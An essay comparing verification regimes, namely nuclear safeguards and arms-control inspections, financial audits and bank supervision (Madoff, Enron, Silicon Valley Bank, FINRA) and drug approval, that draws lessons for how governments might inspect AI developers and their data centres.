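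The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September, another team in Baghdad found documents on the weapons work. Iraqi guards held the team in a car park for four days because it refused to return them.

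The earlier inspectors had checked whether the declared fuel was still there and correctly found that it was. The IAEA had the legal power to ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had never used that power at an undeclared site and had little idea where to look.

Even the declared fuel was less secure than it seemed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from the uranium in its inspected fuel. Inspectors visited about every six months, so Iraq could hope to make substantial progress before anyone noticed. The bombing in January 1991 ended the attempt.

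In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to deal with undeclared nuclear work. A country that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, its factories for centrifuge parts and the other buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at a day's notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to take samples at places the country hasn't declared. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up the tiny uranium particles that enrichment plants shed, and a laboratory can tell from a particle how highly enriched the uranium is.

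Under the older agreement alone, the agency can conclude only that a country's *declared* nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. For a country that also has the protocol, it can conclude after a long review that *all* nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. This is still a judgment, since nobody can search a whole country.

The IAEA counted 136 countries with the Additional Protocol in force around 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021. Iraq, by contrast, had to accept inspections anywhere in the country because it had lost the 1991 Gulf War.

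### How North Korea got caught and got away

Before 1992, North Korea let inspectors check little more than a research reactor that the Soviet Union had supplied. That year, a broader agreement required by the NPT opened the rest of its declared nuclear programme to them. North Korea told them it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors took samples at the plant in Yongbyon and found that North Korea must have separated plutonium several times.

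Inspectors could tell that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once because they could measure how long ago each sample was separated. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again as the plutonium decays. After *t* years, the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1, or about 5% after one year and 16% after three. Plutonium from a single batch should all give the same age, but North Korea's samples gave several.

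In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice ran out.

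The discovery led to a 1994 deal with the United States, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, but it lasted only as long as both sides wanted the deal. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

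If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it could have kept passing its inspections for years. North Korea failed its inspections within months and still got nuclear weapons. Better laboratory work would not have prevented this, because North Korea could end the inspections and nobody was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it.

### Iran after the bombing

Iran has kept inspectors out of its most important sites since Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before November 2026.

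Just before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that Iran could make up to ten weapons if it enriched this stock further. The agency no longer knows where the uranium is or how much is left. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly adds that this is a failure of control, not proof that Iran has diverted anything.

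Libnanews also describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks began first. Seventeen months later, inspectors still didn't know exactly where the plant was, and the IAEA said the agency was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

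The Board found Iran in breach in June 2026. On September 9 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association thinks the council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any resolution (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). When the Board reported Iran under the same procedure in 2006, the council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. The rules were the same in both years, but the permanent members' willingness to enforce them had changed.

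Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says the strikes have made safe access impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical obstacle. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said in November that Iran would not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war, which had resumed in February 2026, had definitively ended. He suspected that the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said the agency could not demand access to sites under threat while it refused to condemn the attacks.

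These arguments serve Iran's interests, but Gharibabadi's deserves to be taken seriously. An inspector's report on a damaged plant could tell an attacker what to hit next, and governments that fear this will show inspectors less. His argument would be more persuasive if Iran had supplied the information that doesn't require a visit, but according to the Arms Control Association, Iran has also refused to give the agency updated reports on its nuclear material.

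Some monitoring is possible from outside because satellites can show construction. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. But satellites cannot show canisters of uranium inside a tunnel.

### "Trust, but verify"

The best-known slogan about verification, "trust, but verify", comes from talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which already had thousands of nuclear weapons each. Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russia, taught President Ronald Reagan the Russian proverb (*doveryai, no proveryai*) in the years before he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. When Reagan repeated it at the signing ceremony on December 8, 1987, Gorbachev complained that he said it at every meeting,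 and Reagan replied that he liked it.

The proverb is useful in diplomacy because it lets people ask for evidence without calling anyone a liar. It is a slightly odd description of arms control, since a country that could verify everything would have no need to trust. In 2013 John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said an agreement on Syria's chemical weapons would have to meet the standard of "verify and verify".

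The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The U.S. Department of Defense says that by July 1987 the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to exchange data and allow some on-site inspection. The United States then dropped its earlier demand to inspect almost any site at short notice, partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right on American soil.

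Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave the other a list of its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles' destruction, confirmed that bases had closed, and could come back at short notice. Crews burned, blew up or cut in half most of the missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts 2,692 missiles in all, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. US inspectors observed each elimination at the Soviet sites, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

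Destroying old missiles doesn't stop a factory from making new ones, so the United States and the Soviet Union each kept up to 30 inspectors living outside a factory gate on the other's territory. The Soviets were at Magna in Utah and the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage, so a banned missile could have left the plant disguised as a legal one. The inspectors checked vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, and didn't need to go inside and learn how the factory built its missiles.

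The inspections ended on June 1, 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, as both sides had agreed from the start, but the ban continued. From at least 2013, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, the United States complained that Russia was breaking it. The dispute was over a cruise missile called the 9M729. American intelligence officials said Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, but together the two kinds of test gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

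Russia said the missile couldn't fly that far, and accused the United States of building launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 it displayed the weapon's launch canister, but a missile's range can't be determined from its canister. The United States left the treaty that August. Longer inspections might not have caught the missile, because the Americans had watched one factory gate and a list of old bases, but they would have given the two sides a routine way to raise a complaint.

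New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that Vladimir Putin offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for a while, but that Washington did not want to restrain itself while China was building up. It also says that, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries have no arms control treaty, no tacit arrangement and no talks on a new treaty.

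The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply.

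The United States and Russia still follow some Cold War practices, such as warning each other before certain missile launches and running crisis centres around the clock, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The paper suggests that these two countries and China could voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China would be unlikely to exceed anyway. Countries can count each other's silos and bombers fairly well by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile, so they would have to take part of that commitment on trust.

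### Why software is harder to inspect

Nuclear inspectors depend on physical facts that don't hold for software. Plutonium barely exists in nature and uranium is hard to enrich, so there is not much material to watch. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the stock no longer matches the records. The same check would miss the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

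The significant quantity has also stayed useful for decades because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change. But a limit on computing power goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation.

Nuclear work leaves physical traces. Samples from Yongbyon showed that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, and it is very hard to clean every particle out of an enrichment plant. Computers keep records of a training run, but the owner can delete or alter them. An examiner can learn a good deal about what a finished model can do, provided the examiner knows the model exists and has access to it.

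AI comes closest to meeting the condition of size. A calutron hall or a missile is hard to hide. Software takes up almost no room, but developers train the largest models in enormous data centres, so these and the chips inside them are the most promising things to inspect. Inspectors would still face the problem they had in Iraq, because checking every declared data centre would not reveal an undeclared one.

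The last condition, governments' willingness to let inspectors in, is political. The Americans and Soviets accepted inspectors because each badly wanted to see what the other was doing. AI rivals might come to want the same, but they would probably have to reveal more. The inspectors at Votkinsk could measure a crate without learning how to build the missile inside it, whereas someone judging whether a model is dangerous may need to use the model and read its developer's private test results.

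## Finance: auditors paid by their clients and examiners stationed in banks

Financial regulators already have much of the access that inspectors of AI would need. They can demand a firm's private records, question its staff and, at the biggest banks, keep their own examiners in the building. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets, demanded records from Bernard Madoff and questioned him under oath, but he went on stealing until he confessed in December 2008.

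Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones and invents the profits. He was easy to trust because he had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange (ABC News, *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*) and had served on SEC advisory committees. His firm also had a large, real business trading shares, alongside the client accounts whose trades he made up.

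H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, spent eight months investigating how the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he told the Senate that the SEC had received six serious complaints since 1992. The most detailed came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, who sent versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the last version, he listed about 30 warning signs, including returns that were far too steady and more options trading than seemed possible, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

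The SEC could quite easily have checked whether Madoff held the shares he reported. A central company, the Depository Trust Company (DTC), usually records which firm holds American shares. In January 2005, one account statement from Madoff showed $2.5 billion in shares of large companies, but DTC's records showed that he held less than $18 million of them, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*.

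SEC staff came close to checking Madoff's trades several times. In 1992 they got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulator for trading data, but didn't send it because they thought the data would take too long to read. Another team wrote to a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades. The institution replied that his account had no transactions in the period they had asked about, and the official who received the reply did nothing. In 2006 Madoff gave the SEC his DTC account number. "I thought it was the end, game over," he said later, according to the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*, but nobody from the SEC called DTC.

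Kotz found no evidence that a bribe or an improper connection had influenced the SEC staff. Many of them were inexperienced, and they mostly looked for lesser offences, such as trading ahead of clients' orders. They caught Madoff contradicting himself but accepted his explanations. One SEC manager took an instant dislike to Markopolos and wouldn't pick up the thick file he had brought. The staff were judging the two men's characters when they could have checked the trades. Madoff's own paperwork was worthless as evidence, because people who run Ponzi schemes are "not going to hesitate to lie to create records", as a senior SEC examiner put it in Stabroek News' *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009).

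The failed examinations also did harm, because Madoff mentioned them to nervous investors and some found them reassuring. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a fund is a fraud, then hears that examiners found nothing. If examiners catch four frauds in five, she should lower her estimate to about 5%. If they catch only one in twenty, she should lower it only to about 19%. Outsiders usually don't know how likely an examination was to catch a fraud. Some private firms with no legal powers did better than the SEC, because they understood options trading well enough to see that Madoff's story was impossible, and they didn't invest with him.

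An AI company's own account of its training and testing has the same weakness as Madoff's paperwork, because the party being checked writes it. The closest thing to DTC may be the cloud provider that rents out the computers, since its bills record how much computing a developer used. Those bills would reveal a large training run that the developer had hidden, but they wouldn't show what the resulting model could do.

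### What Enron paid its auditor

Most companies' accounts are harder to check than Madoff's, because no single outsider has a record that would show whether they are accurate. The law therefore requires public companies to hire and pay an auditor, an accounting firm that examines their books and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them.

In 2000 Enron, a Houston energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was moving debts and losses into partnerships that it left out of its accounts, and Andersen approved the accounts. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. The next month, Enron complained about Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own experts, who had objected to some of Enron's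 accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron's work. That November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have survived without them. But the career of the partner in charge of the account depended on keeping Enron as a client. This is a reason for caution about any large firm that evaluates AI companies for a fee, including Accenture, because the people who write the findings may depend on a client that the firm could do without.

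Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of directors independent of the company's management must hire, pay and supervise the auditor, and the partner in charge must hand over the account after five years. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. *Under New Leadership* (2025) describes this as the point when Congress gave up on self-regulation for auditors.

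Under the Act, companies still choose and pay their auditors. The directors on the committee ought to want an honest audit more than managers do, but they also answer to shareholders, who may prefer not to hear bad news about their investment.

In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its Houston staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Its collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, which made regulators' strongest penalty harder to use again. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial. Governments may find it just as hard to shut down one of a handful of frontier AI developers.

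### Whether audits improved

The best evidence that the new inspections helped comes from abroad. Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States need audits that meet American rules, but for years some governments, including China's, refused to let the PCAOB inspect the auditors. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. Auditors who could expect an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more willing to give a client bad news.

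China agreed to admit PCAOB inspectors in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if it kept refusing. The PCAOB then examined eight audits by two firms in mainland China and Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven. Iran and North Korea could refuse nuclear inspectors because they were prepared to accept the consequences, but China's government evidently decided that keeping its companies' access to American investors was worth the inspections.

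In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors at American firms had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits inspected, down from 46% the year before. At the four biggest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. Auditors can do too little work on accounts that are accurate, so a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. Inspectors also deliberately pick riskier audits, so the figures overstate how common bad work is. Even so, careless audits are still not rare after more than twenty years of inspections.

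Inspectors can also become too close to the people they inspect. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, and from 2015 some of its employees obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so they could revise the files beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI company that knew which tests an evaluator was about to run could prepare in the same way.

Public companies and broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities, fund the PCAOB through a fee, according to CFO Dive, so the board does not depend on audit firms for money. But Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back to* explains that the SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget and standards. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC can also dismiss the members at will.

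The SEC has used this control. The previous PCAOB chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members, led by Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner. The new leaders would probably take more account of the profession's views, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, according to Atkins (2026), *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*. The inspections budget fell by $6 million and the enforcement budget by $4 million, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*.

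Atkins says he wants the PCAOB to concentrate on its core mission, and a former auditor knows where auditors take shortcuts. The cuts may prove sensible. Still, Congress created the PCAOB to be independent of the accounting profession, and that independence now depends a good deal on who runs the SEC. Audit firms neither appoint nor pay the PCAOB's members, as Madison would have wanted, but the board is still exposed to pressure from political officials who want gentler oversight.

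### Auditors assigned at random in Gujarat

Sarbanes-Oxley changed many rules at once for every public company, so nobody can say how much of any improvement came from changing auditors' incentives. An experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat tested those incentives much more directly. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. These auditors had the same conflict of interest as financial auditors, because the plants chose them, paid them and could replace them with more lenient ones.

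The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. For two years, 240 plants carried on as before while 233 used a new system. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

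Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that reports under the old system were largely false. Auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. They reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust from chimneys, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Plants often paid auditors less than proper measurements would cost, and some auditors apparently took no readings at all.

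Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were also more honest at the plants that hadn't hired them, so dishonest character can't be the main explanation.

The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, a fairly small change. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. That makes sense, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for extreme violations, and more honest reports made the worst polluters more likely to face those penalties.

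The experiment can't show which change helped most, because all the treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. Repeat measurements may have been essential, since an auditor on a fixed fee could otherwise have taken the money without visiting the plant. Copying only the central fund might therefore produce weaker results.

More inspections alone would probably not have worked. In a companion experiment, published in 2018, the same four economists arranged for the regulator to roughly double its visits to randomly chosen plants, and pollution hardly changed. Inspectors had already been using their judgment to visit the plants they suspected most, so the extra visits mostly went to plants less likely to face a serious penalty.

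Evaluators could be assigned to AI companies at random and paid from a common fund, though only a few organisations have the necessary skills. Repeating their measurements would be harder, because much of the evidence about a dangerous model comes from experts trying for weeks to make it misbehave, and two good teams can honestly reach different results. Simpler measurements are easier to repeat. An engineer can take a second reading from the same chimney, and anyone with the same model can rerun a fixed set of test questions.

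### Examiners who work inside the bank

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stations resident examiners in the largest American banks. These government supervisors each work full time at a single bank, which neither chooses nor hires them. They are the nearest existing equivalent to the embedded evaluators that AI companies have promised, but they have much stronger legal backing. The New York Fed (2014), the regional branch that supervises Wall Street, says it has a team of 12 to 40 people for each of the most important firms and regularly rotates its staff. Banks must by law give it any document it asks for.

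Examiners can also demand that a bank fix problems. They usually do this through private warnings called "matters requiring attention" or, for urgent problems, "matters requiring immediate attention". If the bank does nothing, the Fed can lower its ratings, which can restrict its growth, or issue a binding order backed by fines.

Examiners' warnings and ratings are confidential. If depositors heard that examiners were worried about a bank, they might all withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiners wanted to prevent. Secrecy also encourages bankers to speak frankly. But it means outsiders cannot tell whether an examiner has been too lenient until the bank fails.

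After the 2008 financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access to find out why supervisors had missed the danger, on condition that the results stayed secret. They became public only because a commission investigating the crisis released them in 2011. According to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*, Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who watered down findings until everyone could agree on them. One supervisor told him that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove that quotation, and he refused.

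Examiners could become lenient without being bribed, because they needed bankers' cooperation to do their jobs. Many thought "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process", in the words of a report quoted in Bloomberg's *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. They may have been right about any single meeting, since a friendly examiner probably hears more. But she also becomes less willing to use what she hears if doing so would end the friendship.

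Beim advised the New York Fed to hire experts willing to be disagreeable. In late 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent 13 years helping banks follow the rules, and stationed her at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her seven months later, by which time she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

The recordings cover a deal in which Goldman temporarily held some shares for Santander, a Spanish bank, for a fee of about $40 million. The deal made Santander look financially stronger than it might have been. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, called it "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require the Fed to say it had no objection. But when a Goldman executive said the clause didn't require Goldman to get approval, the examiners moved on. Afterwards one of them worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from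 telling them about such deals, although the law required Goldman to answer their questions.

Segarra's own dispute was over Goldman's handling of conflicts of interest. She concluded that the bank had no proper firm-wide policy for them, and her boss spent 40 minutes trying to change her mind. She refused, but said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings. A week later she lost her job. She sued, and a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether her account was true.

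The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra solely for poor performance. It adds that she had never been an examiner before, that senior staff took her concerns seriously, and that she had asked for $7 million to settle. Dudley told senators that a committee had "fully vetted" her finding and rejected it, according to ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman*. A supervisor must be able to overrule a mistaken examiner, and some colleagues found Segarra abrasive. The recordings don't prove that the Fed punished her for her views, but they are much stronger evidence that her colleagues were reluctant to confront Goldman, because those colleagues didn't expect outsiders to hear them.

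An organisation could overrule its examiners without hiding the disagreement. If Segarra's boss had sent his superiors her finding with his objections attached, they could have compared the two. Andersen's treatment of Carl Bass suggests that reporting disagreements this way would help private auditors as much as public examiners.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the information and legal powers they needed, but they still acted too late. The bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021 as its customers, technology companies, deposited money they had raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth only about 80% of its face value once similar new bonds pay 4%. Most of the deposits were above the limit for government insurance,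 so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

When interest rates rose in 2022, the bank's bonds lost value and its customers began to withdraw money. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning.

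The Fed published its own investigation seven weeks later. The bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023). In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rates, but they did not issue a formal warning about them until November 2022 (Federal Reserve, *Key Takeaways*).

Meanwhile, when the bank's own model showed that it was taking too much interest-rate risk, the bank changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their money there. It also repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, these failures broke a regulation and should have led to an urgent warning. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". They then spent more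 than seven months preparing an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

The Federal Reserve concluded that individual examiners "often identified core issues but then failed to take collective action", and noted the resemblance to Beim's 2009 findings. Supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking agreement. The bank's good ratings as a smaller firm made a downgrade awkward, because someone would have had to explain why a bank rated satisfactory in July had serious problems in November. After 2019, Fed policy also put more of the burden of proof on supervisors. They could have acted sooner on weaker evidence, but they would then have disciplined some banks that were in no real danger.

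Both main investigations into the failure have raised questions about their independence. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the 2023 review, had been in charge of supervision for the bank's last eight months. His reviewers partly blamed the looser rules introduced in 2019 by his predecessor, Randal Quarles. In 2026 Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, who had voted for those rules, hired the consulting firm Starling to look again. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Quarles. Yet both reviews found that examiners had been slow to act. Because Barr and Bowman had opposite incentives in judging the 2019 rules, this shared finding is more convincing than either review alone.

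Bowman has used Starling's early findings to reorganise supervision. She said in October 2026 that the Fed's many committees had become "a source for plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Five regional leaders will each be responsible for all the Fed's supervision in their area. This could well help, because a named person finds it harder than a committee to leave a problem unresolved.

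Some of Bowman's other changes may make examiners more hesitant. Under principles the Fed issued in November 2025, examiners should generally accept a bank's word that it has fixed a problem if its internal audit department confirms the fix and they have rated that department satisfactory (Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*). The Fed also planned to drop old warnings that concerned procedures rather than serious financial danger, according to Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws*. Bowman has a point that examiners can lose sight of a large danger among dozens of complaints about paperwork, and Silicon Valley Bank's 31 warnings may be an example. But Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites several anonymous sources who said the Fed had sidelined or removed some examiners after banks complained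 to her. This remains an allegation. If it is true, other examiners will have learned to avoid complaints, which they can do most quickly by finding fewer problems.

An AI evaluator might have even less time to act than the bank's supervisors, who needed more than seven months to write an agreement, while the bank failed in two days. Rules set in advance could trigger some responses automatically. For instance, a bank that failed its own withdrawal test twice might have to stop growing until it passed. The supervisors would then have needed to reach agreement only if they wanted to lift the restriction.

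### FINRA, an industry regulator under a public one

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit funded by the brokerage industry, oversees American stockbrokers. It was formed in 2007 from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar body for AI.

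FINRA has power because almost any firm that wants to sell shares to the American public has to join it. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. It sets licensing exams, inspects firms, and writes rules, which usually need the SEC's approval. It can also fine brokers or ban them from the business for life. Anyone it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Members' fees cover most of its costs. Its board includes industry representatives, but people from outside the industry outnumber them.

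FINRA's great strength is that it collects records of orders and trades from thousands of firms, so it can check one firm's account of its trading against the other firms' records. Kotz's investigators used FINRA's data when they reconstructed Madoff's supposed trading, and the letter that SEC examiners never sent was a request to the NASD for this kind of data. Taxpayers don't fund this work, so FINRA can pay for specialists without waiting for Congress.

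FINRA's members can be hard to shame, however. In a 2019 study, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to follow financial advisers in the United States. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as selling customers unsuitable investments. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost them found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. FINRA could have banned more of them and had published their records, yet some firms specialised in hiring them. Publishing a bad finding therefore does little when customers don't look it up, and many of these advisers' customers were older or less familiar with finance.

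The industry may also influence its regulator. Madoff once chaired the NASD's board. The SEC's supervision is meant to prevent favouritism, although its own record with Madoff was no better. Courts have begun to ask for more of that supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't put a company out of business on its own authority. A private AI regulator in the United States would face the same legal limit, so it could not order an immediate and permanent shutdown unless a government agency was ready to review the order quickly.

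FINRA also has thousands of members with competing interests, and can discipline or expel almost any of them with little effect on its budget. An AI version would have perhaps half a dozen major members, each paying a large part of the budget. Two of them could weaken it by threatening to withhold cooperation, unless the law made both the fees and the membership compulsory.

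## Medicines: proof to a regulator before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a new medicine before anyone can buy it, whereas FINRA can usually punish a broker only after he has sold someone a bad investment. The drug company has the burden of proving that the drug is safe and that it works, and can't sell it if the evidence is inconclusive.

Congress put the burden of proof on drug companies in two steps. In 1937 an American firm dissolved a drug for infections in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. No law had required a test. The first step was a 1938 act that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Officials could block the drug or delay it by asking for more data, according to a history by the FDA. But they had only 60 days to object, and if they missed the deadline, the company could start selling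 without their approval.

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval for a drug, where previously the agency's silence had counted as approval. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies by qualified experts. It kept the 1938 rule that officials must refuse a drug if they have too little information to judge its safety.

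### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that was already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start, as she recalled in an oral history published by the FDA.

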